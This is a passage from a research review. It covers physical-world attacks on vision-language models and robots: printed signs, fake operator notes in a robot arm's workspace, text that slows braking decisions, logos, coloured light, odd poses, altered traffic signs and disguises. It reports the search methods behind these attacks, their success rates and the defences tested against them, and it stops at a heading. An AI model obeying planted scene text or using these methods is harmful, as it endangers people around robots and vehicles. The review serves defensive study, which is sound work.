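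The UC Santa Cruz news article *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the research team does not yet know why appearance makes such a difference. Without an explanation, an attacker has to find effective colours by trial and error. The researchers also tried searches that use a model's weights, but these did not do significantly better than the black-box version.

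### When the sign contradicts the operator

CHAI's tasks give the model a good deal of freedom to decide which roof is safe or what the car should do. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that such tasks don't test what happens when a sign conflicts with a user's explicit instruction, and they built tasks that do. Some signs were helpful, such as a warning that a microwave was out of use, and others were misleading. Across seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual signals often influenced fewer than 10% of decisions, even when the models could read the text well. Models with better spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones.

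Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested the same kind of conflict with printed notes in a real robot's workspace. An overhead camera photographed a table with a robot arm, plastic fruit and vegetables, and three coloured baskets. The operator told the model to put a fruit in the blue basket, either directly or by stating a sorting rule. The researchers wrote 20 attack notes, without optimising their wording or appearance, and one harmless greeting for comparison. They tested all 21 notes with three models, three forms of the instruction and three arrangements of the table, ten times each, for 5,670 trials.

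The attack notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, while the greeting never produced an attacker's outcome. Success rates varied widely with the type of note, and the ranges below cover the three forms of the operator's instruction.

| What the note did | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a place or basket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
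| Replaced the sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Contradicted the instruction | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| Claimed to come from an operator or system | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |

In this task, commands that claimed authority were far more effective than labels. This does not show that false labels are generally weak, because none of the labels gave an object a false name, and some did not make clear which basket the robot should use. A vague label is unlikely to change the model's choice when the operator has already named the right basket.

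Notes that replaced the sorting rule worked only when the operator had stated a rule, so a more detailed instruction made the robot easier to mislead.

Samarakoon and colleagues also searched the models' brief explanations for references to the note, and found one in 99.9% of successful attacks. This allowed them to split the success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ share of trials that mention the note × share of those in which the model complies.

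GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those, so the attack's overall success rate was about 27%. The rate for Gemini was similar because it mentioned the note more often (52.1%) but complied less often when it did (56.4%). Qwen mentioned the note in 24.2% of trials and complied in 20.7% of those. Models with similar overall rates can therefore fail for different reasons. A model may also read a note without mentioning it, so the mention rate may understate how often the models read the note.

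The number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each model faced 180 different combinations of attack note, instruction and table layout. The ten repeats of each trial were not independent tests, because the researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible. The models also only produced plans, without moving the arm.

### Text that slows a decision

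A machine can also fail by deciding too late. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for readable text that makes a model reason for longer than necessary. A generative model's response time grows roughly in line with the length of its answer, so if text in the scene raises a difficult side question, the model may work through it before outputting a braking decision.

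The researchers generated 1,500 candidate texts and tested them on an open model, Gemma 3. They then refined the most effective ones with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines parts of successful candidates, alters them slightly and keeps the best. To save time, they scored most candidates on only the first 32 tokens of the reply, looking for words that had come before long answers in the first round. This score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full response time. The search needed many queries to Gemma 3, but no gradients.

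They tested the four best texts on 3,000 new road photographs, adding the text digitally. The strongest text for each model multiplied response time by 6.96 for Gemma 3, 3.11 for Qwen3-VL and 2.24 for Kimi-VL. The weakest text for Kimi-VL multiplied its response time by only 1.15. The searches had not used Qwen3-VL or Kimi-VL, so the slowdowns on those two models show that the texts can transfer. In a separate test on 100 pictures, unrelated text of similar form left all three models' response times almost unchanged, at 0.97 to 1.04 times normal. The delay therefore depends on what the text leads the model to think about, not just on the extra text to read.

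In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer when the picture contained unrelated text and 47.7 seconds when it contained an optimised text. With the optimised text, it kept returning to a hypothetical dilemma, identifying a mismatch with the scene and starting again. An extra 40 seconds could be serious for a moving machine, but a system that takes eight seconds to reply is already too slow for an emergency on the road. The attack is a more realistic concern for slower tasks, or for systems with much faster models, if it slows responses by the same factor there.

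For the physical test, Han and colleagues placed a printed A3 sheet about 1.9 metres from a camera on a robotic vehicle in an office. The text multiplied response time by 4.74 for Kimi-VL, 2.06 for Qwen3-VL and 2.03 for Gemma 3. The test covered one static scene, with three measurements per model. The texts were several sentences long, so a vehicle passing at speed might not see them clearly enough to read. They did not test whether the delay would cause a moving robot to fail.

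### What was simulated and what was real

The studies combine real and simulated elements in different ways, so a test with a printed sign did not necessarily involve a moving machine.

| Test | Scene | Attack text | Did a machine act on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues, driving questions | Road photographs and simulated streets | Mostly digital | No |
| Burbano and colleagues, landing | Simulated | Simulated | Yes, a simulated drone in one test |
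| Burbano and colleagues, driving | Road photographs | Digital | No |
| Burbano and colleagues, vehicle search | Simulated | Digital | No |
| Burbano and colleagues, hallway | Real | Printed | A small car, but with no reported count of collisions |
| Iranmanesh and Liu, household robot | Simulated | Simulated stickers | Yes, a simulated robot |
| Samarakoon and colleagues, robot arm | Real | Printed | No |
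| Han and colleagues, slowdown | Road photographs and a real office | Digital and printed | No |

Some of the models were commercial products, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the machines and surrounding software were research systems. Burbano and colleagues justify using general-purpose models by noting that some commercial drone controllers let users connect such models. They did not test models trained specifically for driving or flying, and they leave open how such training would affect the attack.

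The success rates also measure how often an attack changes a model's decision, not how likely an accident is. A separate emergency brake might stop a car before it carries out a command to drive into an obstacle. The same brake would not stop a drone from following the wrong car or a robot from delivering the wrong object, because neither is about to hit anything.

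## Which other changes to a scene mislead these models without gradients?

Logos, coloured light and unusual poses can all make a vision-language model misidentify what it is shown, although none of them contains a false statement. On older models, some of these changes reduced accuracy as much as a misleading word did. But most of the tests altered digital pictures, and the searches for light and poses aimed for any wrong answer rather than a particular one. Altered traffic signs and disguises have been tested almost entirely on specialised object detectors, so there is little direct evidence of how they affect vision-language models.

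### Logos and symbols

A model can associate a mark with a category because the two often appeared together in its training data. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* describes a known case in which Chinese characters often appeared in ImageNet's pictures of cartons, and models learned to classify other pictures containing such characters as "carton". Web pictures often contain branding, so Qraitem and colleagues searched for other marks with the same effect.

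The researchers used CLIP to retrieve about 87,000 candidate marks from Conceptual 12M by matching pictures to descriptions such as "a photo of a graphic". A text-reading program sorted these into plain text, graphics containing text and graphics without text, and the researchers removed any text that spelled out a category name. They then pasted each candidate onto pictures from other categories, only ten per category, and counted how often the model switched to the category they wanted. For the best candidates, they also searched for the most effective position, usually the top centre. The method requires many answers from the target model or a similar one, but no gradients.

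The attacks succeeded up to 90% of the time. Plain text worked best, even though it did not match the category name exactly, followed by graphics containing text and then graphics without any. Combining text with a graphic raised success to nearly 100% in some cases. The researchers counted only pictures that the model still classified correctly when a blank patch covered the same spot, so hiding part of the object was not enough to cause the errors. But some tasks had few possible answers, two for gender and four for age, and the attacks worked better on human attributes than on aircraft or countries.

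Some of the wordless marks share a colour or theme with the category, such as brown logos for "brown hair" and medical symbols for "senior". Others would be hard to guess, such as a Wi-Fi icon for the aircraft maker Airbus. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) found that generative models often report text in logos that contain none, even when the logos are flipped, rotated or blurred. A familiar logo may therefore affect a model much as the brand's written name would.

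Marks found using one model generally worked on others too, though less well on SigLIP. Smaller or more transparent marks were less effective, and wordless graphics lost their effect fastest. Qraitem and colleagues pasted all the marks digitally, so they did not measure how well a printed logo works in front of a camera.

### Shadows and coloured light

Light changes the colours and contrasts that an image encoder receives without changing the object. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used this to relight 300 photographs with three simulated lamps. The brightness added at a point z is

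F(z) = Σ_i I_i · exp(−‖z − c_i‖² / 2r_i²),

where c_i is the centre of lamp i, I_i its intensity and r_i its spread. At a distance r_i from the centre, a lamp contributes about 61% of its peak brightness. An image generator redraws the photograph under this lighting, and an evolutionary search tries 20 settings at a time, keeps the best and samples the next 20 near them. After 200 rounds, it has tested up to 4,000 versions of one photograph.

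Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, used the same photographs but added a single half-transparent triangle of colour. Nine numbers set its position, size, shape and colour. The triangle covers at most about 5% of a square picture. A genetic algorithm looks for the lowest value of

L = log(p_true + ε) − H(p),

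where p_true is the probability of the correct label, ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, and H(p) is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more labels. The search therefore rewards confusion in general and has no preferred wrong answer.

The table gives the accuracy of four CLIP-style models choosing among 80 categories. The shadow and natural-light attacks come from earlier work on traffic-sign classifiers.

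| Change to the picture | OpenCLIP ViT-B-16 | MetaCLIP ViT-L-14 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G-14 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Natural-light attack | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Shadow attack | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Random relighting | 71% | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Relighting found by search | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Coloured triangle found by search | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

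OpenAI's model lost 26 points from random relighting alone, more than half of the 42 it lost after the search. Some of that loss may come from the image generator, which redraws the whole picture and can change more than the lighting. GPT-4o rated the original photographs 3.65 for naturalness on a four-point scale and the optimised ones about 2.1. Zhao and colleagues did not test randomly chosen triangles, so their results don't show how much of the effect depends on the search.

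The errors carried over to generative models. On questions about the photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 68% without any change, 59% with random relighting, 48% with optimised relighting and 24% with the triangle. The researchers had prepared these pictures using CLIP encoders, without querying LLaVA. Shadows lowered its score by only one point.

Zhao and colleagues also projected triangles onto real objects with a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out. They filmed each object for five to seven seconds and found frames in which models mistook a backpack for a vase or a computer mouse for a remote control. They report success rates for individual videos but no total across objects. OpenAI's CLIP had been the easiest of the four models to mislead digitally, but in the videos the light misled it less often than it misled OpenCLIP or EVA-CLIP. Digital results may not carry over to real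 objects, partly because blending a colour into a picture can darken a surface, whereas a torch can only add light.

### Unusual poses and viewpoints

Photographs on the web mostly show objects upright and from familiar angles. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much models depend on such views. Their program cuts an object out of a photograph, reconstructs it in three dimensions, changes its angle, position and size, and puts it back into the scene. It uses an evolutionary search to find poses that lower CLIP's probability for the correct name, and penalizes pictures that look unnatural.

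| Model and task | Original picture | Random pose | Pose found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B-16, naming objects | 98.0% | 62.6% | 18.0% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G-14, naming objects | 81.0% | 55.7% | 15.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, answering questions | 68.6% | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o, answering questions | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.3% |

The search made a large difference when models named objects but a much smaller one when they answered questions. GPT-4o lost 19 points with random poses and 25 with optimised ones, so about three-quarters of the loss required no search. The researchers prepared GPT-4o's pictures using OpenAI's CLIP, which may explain part of the difference.

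Distortions introduced by the program could also have caused some errors. Even with the penalty for unnatural pictures, GPT-4o rated the generated pictures only about 2.5 out of 5 for realism. Ruan and colleagues therefore recreated the poses with 12 real objects and filmed them. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100% to 51.3%, compared with zero on the generated pictures. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 83.3% to 33.6% on multiple-choice questions. Real poses can mislead models, though less than the generated pictures suggested. The videos supplied 3,807 frames, but frames of the same object are not independent tests, and the researchers did not film random poses for comparison.

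None of these light or pose experiments included the leading models of 2026. The researchers also collected 215 difficult pictures and tested 13 models on them. Most of the models scored below 50%. Claude 3, which is several generations old, scored 30%.

An attacker can also exploit viewpoint without moving the target, by making a pattern that looks like an object only from one position. *PHANTOM* (2025) tested such illusions on object detectors, not vision-language models, and reports 100% success at 7 to 8 metres in daytime driving simulations.

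### Phantom signs

Earlier attacks on driver-assistance systems used the shape of a familiar object as a decoy. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes work by Nassi and colleagues, who projected flat images of pedestrians and road signs that the systems treated as real objects. According to a Wired article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, showing an image for 0.42 seconds was enough to affect a Tesla, and 0.125 seconds was enough to affect a Mobileye system.

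*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attack that hides a traffic sign in a printed advertisement. A Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera, accepted the sign as genuine because its detector did not consider a sign's colour or surroundings. The paper also shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign without any attack. None of these systems was a vision-language model, and a model that understands more of the scene might reject some of the decoys. Traffic-sign classifiers remain vulnerable to shadows, natural light and printed patches, according to *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026).

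### Testing altered signs on commercial cars

Laboratory success rates can be a poor guide to what happens in a product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 with altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They rebuilt three published gradient-based attacks that place printed patches on a sign so that a detector misses it. Because the cars' software was secret, they computed the patches on two public detectors and relied on the patches transferring to the cars.

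Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. These five pairings of car and sign type, tested with three attacks and two public detectors, gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times. Two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

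One likely reason is that most of the cars remembered signs. The researchers showed a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past its position. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once. If the car has m separate chances to detect a sign and the attack succeeds with probability f_j at chance j, then

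hiding succeeds with probability Π_j f_j, and
a false sign appears with probability 1 − Π_j (1 − f_j).

With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, an attack hides a sign all five times about 3% of the time and makes a false sign appear at least once about 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to measurements of printed signs on public detectors. For attacks tested on the same detector they were computed on, the average success rates of the three hiding methods fell from 47.5–87.1% to 5.2–45.1%.

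Memory can't explain every result. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that failed did remember them. The researchers could not inspect the software and do not rule out other causes. For safety, they also drove at only 5 mph, which gave the cars more chances to detect the sign than normal driving would. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph, and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

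The same memory could make false signs more dangerous, because a single mistaken detection is enough. A single misread sticker was also enough to mislead the household robot in Iranmanesh and Liu's simulation. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, but they applied the formula to one research team's attacks transferred between public detectors. It gave a success rate of 12.4% for hiding signs and 64.2% for false signs.

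Other attacks have worked on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes computed signs that consistently misled one car's system. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports success rates of up to 97% on two best-selling cars. Its signs came from an image generator guided by a score from CLIP, so the result doesn't show what someone could achieve with paint and judgement alone. An attack that works on one car may also fail completely on another.

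### Disguise

Whereas a decoy imitates the features that a detector uses to recognise an object, a disguise hides them. The best-known military example is a test of a robot from Squad X, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Paul Scharre describes the test in *Four Battlegrounds*, and Business Insider retells it. Eight Marines spent six days helping engineers train the robot to recognise people, then tried to approach and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and another carried branches from a fir tree. The robot detected none of them, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*.

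The Marines needed no access to the software, though they probably learned something about it from six days of working with the robot. The system looked for human shapes and movement, which neither a box nor a somersault provided. The press reports all rely on Scharre's book and give no error rates. A vision-language model might not recognise a person under a box either, but it could report a moving box, which an operator would find suspicious.

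In a second example, from the war in Ukraine, US defence officials told DefenseScoop about images of Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings, presumably to stop recognition software from identifying the aircraft. One official said that laying out tyres takes far less time than retraining a model. The officials inferred the purpose from the images and gave no evidence that the tyres worked.

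### How these changes compare with text

The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their success rates can't rank the methods. The practical differences are clearer.

| Change | Finding one that works | What a person would notice | Control over the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | A guess, or a search with many queries | The words, if they are legible | Can name a false object or a wanted action |
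| Logos and symbols | A search through thousands of marks | Often just a brand or a picture | Can favour a chosen category, but less reliably without words |
| Coloured light | Up to thousands of trials per scene | A coloured patch that disappears with the light | Little in the published searches |
| Unusual pose | None for a random pose, more for the worst one | An object lying or standing oddly | Little in the published searches |
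| Disguise | Mostly judgement and trial | Usually obvious from nearby | Hides the object without choosing what the model reports instead |

The materials are cheap in every case, and a torch and a plastic sheet cost little more than a printed sign. But the best triangle depends on the object, the camera and the model, so the attacker has to search again for each scene. By contrast, Burbano and colleagues found that a sign can work across many scenes, including pictures their search had not used. The attacker also has to keep the light in place or, when changing an object's pose, be able to move the object.

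A logo on a bag attracts less suspicion than a written order to a machine, which helps the attacker if someone might check the scene. But the attacker gives up much of the control that text provides. The searches over lighting and poses in the studies by Zhao, Liu and Ruan rewarded any error, although such a search could in principle aim for a chosen wrong label. Text can specify an action as well as a label. For example, one of Burbano and colleagues' signs led GPT-4o to recommend turning left despite a real stop sign in the scene.

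## Which defences work, and why can a model not simply ignore text?

A model that ignored all writing in a scene would be immune to typographic attacks, but it could not read a speed limit or a notice that a bridge is closed. Written words are often the best evidence in a picture. A police car, for example, may differ from an ordinary car of the same make mainly in its markings. A useful defence therefore has to reduce the influence of false text while still letting the model use true text.

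Several defences restore much of the accuracy that CLIP-style models lose under attack, though the strongest ones make the model worse at reading. Generative models can learn to read or ignore text depending on the question, at least for questions like those in their training. For all the accuracies below, the researchers chose the attack text without regard to the defence.

### What a model loses when it learns to ignore text

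Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, measured this trade-off on about 25,000 photographs that contain real text. Each photograph had two questions, one that requires reading and one that asks which of four objects is present. They added misleading text without covering the existing writing. The added text named one of the three wrong options for the object question and contradicted the true answer for the reading question, for instance "Go" where the answer was "Stop".

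Six open generative models received extra training in two ways, each with 16,000 examples. One training set contained only questions about objects in pictures with false words, so the model had no reason to read. The other was half these questions and half reading questions. The table gives accuracy on object questions with a false word in the picture, and scores on reading questions without one.

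| Model | Objects, before | Objects, ignore-only training | Objects, mixed training | Reading, before | Reading, ignore-only training | Reading, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 49.5% | 30.3% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.3% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 54.5% | 15.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.9% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 84.6% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 84.1% |
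| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 59.2% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 65.5% | 58.5% | 81.3% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 51.3% | 94.9% | 93.3% | 72.3% | 35.4% | 68.9% |

Ignore-only training nearly eliminated the errors on object questions but lowered every model's reading score, in one case from 54.5% to 15.3%. Mixed training gave almost the same protection and kept most or all of the reading ability. It also helped when a false phrase competed with the real text, raising Qwen2.5-VL's score on those reading questions from 78.1% to 85.3%. The step-by-step prompts that helped LLaVA in Cheng and colleagues' tests improved object accuracy under attack for only four of the six models and lowered reading scores for five.

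In the object results, four of the six models were more accurate after mixed training when the picture contained the most confusing false word than when it contained no added word. Qwen2.5-VL scored 99.2% with the word and 98.0% without it. A likely reason is that the added word was always one of the four options and always wrong, so a model could learn to rule out whichever option it saw printed. A model that had learned this shortcut might reject a true label. The benchmark can't be used to test for this because none of its subsets adds the correct name to a picture.

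Waseda and colleagues also tested which part of the model needs the training. Training only Qwen2.5-VL's language model raised accuracy under attack from 65.9% to 98.5%, while training only its image encoder lowered it slightly, to 62.3%. In a generative model, whether text in an image is read or ignored therefore seems to depend mainly on the language model. Most earlier defences apply to CLIP-style models, which have no language model of this kind.

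### Three early defences for CLIP-style models

The first approach removes written words from the image vector. If one number in the vector recorded the object and another recorded the word, a defender could simply delete the second. CLIP spreads both kinds of information across all 512 numbers, so Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, trained a matrix W that projects the vector onto 256 new directions. Training brings a picture with added text close to the same picture without it, and moves it away from the written word. A further penalty,

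‖I − WWᵀ‖,

where I is the identity matrix, keeps the new directions at right angles to one another and of equal length. This lets the projection discard part of the space without distorting the rest. Without the penalty, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures collapsed to 12.9%.

The projection raised CLIP's accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with false labels, but lowered it from 56.7% to 50.4% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It also removed nearly all of CLIP's reading ability, reducing its success rate at matching pictures of real words to the same words as text from 76.3% to 1.4%.

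A second defence, PAINT, changes the model's weights. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, first gave CLIP extra training on pictures with false labels added by computer. Such training can damage other abilities, so they blended the old and new weights:

θ_patched = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_retrained.

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 it has the retrained weights. The researchers chose a value in between by testing on separate pictures. For OpenAI's ViT-L-14, the blend raised accuracy by 41 points on 110 real photographs of objects that had not appeared in the extra training, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

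Defense-Prefix, the third method, leaves the model alone and changes the labels. Azuma and Matsui learned a single artificial word to put before each category name, so that CLIP compares the picture with "a photo of a [prefix] dog". They trained it to minimise

L = L_defence + 3 L_identity.

The first term penalises wrong answers on pictures with false labels. The second penalises any change in CLIP's probabilities for ordinary pictures. Without the second term, average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 60.9% to 55.4%.

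The comparison uses the same small CLIP model, ViT-B-32, for all three defences. The first two columns are averages over ten image collections, and the last is an average over three sets of photographs.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | False labels added by computer | Real false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| Projection | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |
| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% |
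| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |

The projection lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by more here, 12 points. On pictures of cars with false names added, it did worse than no defence (15.8% against 21.0%). PAINT raised accuracy on real labels by only 8 points, compared with 41 in its creators' test. Part of the difference probably comes from the model, since Ilharco and colleagues found that larger models are more vulnerable to these attacks but also easier to patch. The training pictures also differed.

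Defense-Prefix works without recomputing stored image vectors. It also transferred to an object detector built on CLIP. When the detector received the correct outline of each object, the prefix raised its score on attacked pictures from 25.0 to 41.0, still well below its 65.5 on ordinary ones. When the detector had to find the objects itself, the score rose only from 11.0 to 14.4. The image vector still contains the false word, and the prefix doesn't work for a generative model that uses only CLIP's image encoder, because such a model has no category labels to put the prefix on.

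### Finding the text-reading heads without training

Later methods improve on these three by locating the parts of the encoder that process written text. Hufe and colleagues search for attention heads to remove, which requires many labelled pictures. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, from July 2026, replaces that search with a calculation that uses 1,280 unlabelled pictures and takes less than a minute per model on one graphics processor.

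The method draws many random directions in each head's output and asks which image patches push the output in each direction. For patch j, the push is

A_j (V_j − F),

where A_j is the share of attention the head gives the patch, V_j is how strongly the patch's content points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch with text, where V is 2, and a patch with an object, where V is 0. F is then 1, so the text patch scores 0.5 and the object patch −0.5. The method counts only positive scores and compares their average on text patches with their average elsewhere. A random direction usually means nothing, but with enough of them some will line up with written words.

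The defence treats a head as text-reading if its average score is at least one standard deviation above the others in its layer. It then makes the summary token attend only to itself in those heads, so they pass it no information from the image patches. The table shows the average accuracy of five CLIP models of different sizes. "Edited ImageNet" contains pictures to which an image generator added text such as neon signs, speech balloons and billboards.

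| Defence | RTA-100 | Materzyńska photographs | PAINT photographs | Edited ImageNet | Ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Head removal, same small data | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Concept localisation | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

The new method did best on all four attacked sets and lowered the score on ordinary pictures by half a point. Its lead over head removal is smaller on RTA-100 and the PAINT photographs when head removal can use its full set of labelled pictures. Two of the photograph sets contain fewer than 200 pictures, so a gap of a few points there comes from only a handful of photographs. The result on edited ImageNet is more reliable, because that set is larger and its text differs from the plain lettering that the method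 used to find the heads.

The benefit almost disappears in generative models. On the attacked object questions from *Read or Ignore?*, the concept-localisation method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 70.1% to 71.7%. The largest gain among seven models was 1.7 points, and InternVL3.5-14B gained nothing. Mixed training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 98.7% on the same kind of question. These results fit the finding that training the encoder alone achieves little.

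These encoder defences also make models worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues found that removing attention heads lowered accuracy on a standard collection of photographed words by 8 to 30 points. They recommend such models only where the danger of false text outweighs the value of reading, as it may when classifying skin lesions.

### Masking text and asking two questions

A simpler defence, blurring any text before the picture reaches the model, worked better than head removal in Hufe and colleagues' own tests. An ordinary text detector finds the text to blur. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy under attack was 52.3% without a defence, 72.4% with heads removed and 76.8% with the text blurred. Blurring changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 points for any model. The detector has to run on every picture, whereas a defender removes the heads only once.

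Those attacks used digitally overlaid text in three common typefaces, which is easy for a detector to find. Handwriting on a crumpled note could be harder to detect. A text detector would miss the wordless logos that shifted CLIP's answers in Qraitem and colleagues' tests.

Masking also keeps the original picture available for when the system needs to read text. The system can identify objects from the masked copy and separately read the text from the original. A disagreement between the two results is a warning. A fixed rule should compare them, because the models in *SIGNPOST-Bench* mostly failed to detect such conflicts themselves.

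*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that receives an instruction along with the picture, so it can represent either the object or the text. The encoders in CLIP and LLaVA receive no such instruction. Telling the new encoder to ignore text made it more robust to a false class name printed across the middle of ImageNet pictures.

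Splitting the question works best when the two answers have separate uses. A robot fetching a cup should need only the picture with its text masked, unless the user wants the cup with a particular name on it. A driving system's single decision, whether to proceed, depends on both the road and the signs, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give the signs.

### Attackers who know about the defence

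Security researchers normally test a defence against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around it. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this standard but write that for their method "such an evaluation is not feasible", because an attacker cannot adjust text smoothly by following a gradient. That rules out gradient-based adaptive attacks, but the search that Burbano and colleagues used for CHAI needs only the target's answers, so an attacker could run it unchanged against a defended model.

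The published tests of the projection, PAINT, Defense-Prefix, concept localisation and mixed training all leave this gap. An attacker has an obvious next move against each defence. Against masking, the attacker would use lettering that the detector misses but the model still reads. Against mixed training, the attacker might use a sentence unlike the single words and short phrases in the training pictures, or a true label that the model wrongly denies. Head removal never recovered all the lost accuracy, so some text still affects the model, and an attacker could concentrate a search on that text. It is not known how far such attacks would lower the accuracies in the tables.

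### Checks against other sensors and maps

A machine can also compare what it reads with evidence that a printed word cannot change. A distance sensor would detect the vehicle parked in front of Burbano and colleagues' small car, regardless of the words on that vehicle's sign. A map can list the position of every permanent road sign, so the car can treat an unlisted sign with suspicion.

A check is more useful when its failures are independent of the model's. If a sign misleads the model 80% of the time and an independent check misses 10% of the resulting errors, the combined failure rate is 8%. If the check is a second vision-language model looking at the same sign, it may fail on the same pictures, and the rate could stay close to 80%. Ling and colleagues, for example, found that their commands worked on most of the models they tested.

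Other sensors and maps have limits too. Burbano and colleagues cite earlier attacks that injected false points into the measurements of lidar, a laser distance sensor. Lidar also can't show whether a car belongs to the police or whether a solid-looking roof is strong enough to land on. Maps go out of date and don't include genuine signs at new roadworks.

### Why filtering fails on open streets but can work on closed sites

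Burbano and colleagues argue that filtering text and authenticating instructions protect a machine only in "highly constrained deployment settings". Authentication requires a known set of trusted people, such as the members of a smart speaker's household. On a public street or in a disaster area, a stranger may have a legitimate warning to give. Authentication would reject that warning, and filtering out all text would block it as well. They also mention videos of self-driving cars struggling, even without an attacker, to understand road workers who direct traffic with signs.

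The argument is convincing for open streets, but it does not rule out strong defences elsewhere. A warehouse operator controls which signs hang in the building and can list each one's wording and position. The robot's software can then mask all other text before the image reaches the model. A simple text reader can check each remaining sign against the list, and it cannot execute commands because it only matches strings. An attacker who copies a valid sign would also have to put it in a listed place. Hiding or removing a real sign would still work unless the robot treats a missing sign as a fault.

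The robot arm that Samarakoon and colleagues tested did not need to read the text on the table, because the operator had already said which basket to use. Masking that text would not have hindered the robot, but it would interfere with a task that requires sorting goods by their labels.

### Limiting what a sign may change

When an operator cannot compile a complete list of signs, they can limit what unverified text may do. One rule would let a sign make the machine more cautious but never less. An unknown sign could then make a car slow or stop, but not make it drive towards an obstacle. In Burbano and colleagues' simulated flight, the drone would have to disregard the sign labelling a roof safe and choose by the roofs' appearance.

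This rule makes it easier for attackers to cause delay, because any false stop sign would halt the car. That trade-off is acceptable for many machines, but less so for a drone that has to land immediately, since a false warning on the clear roof could send it to the crowded one.

The rule also doesn't stop false labels, such as the text that passed off a civilian car as a police car, because they contain no instructions. The operator would need a second identifying feature, such as a number plate or a radio signal, before accepting the label.

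Burbano and colleagues propose a broader check, in which the machine assesses whether an instruction suits its physical state, surroundings and mission. They list filters, safety training and provable defences as future work but tested none of them. In their hallway test, GPT-4o's output identified the risk of a collision but still directed the car to proceed. This shows why the model that reads the sign should not be solely responsible for the check. A limit enforced by separate software would have held regardless of the model's output.

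## What do gradients add where they have been compared with signs?

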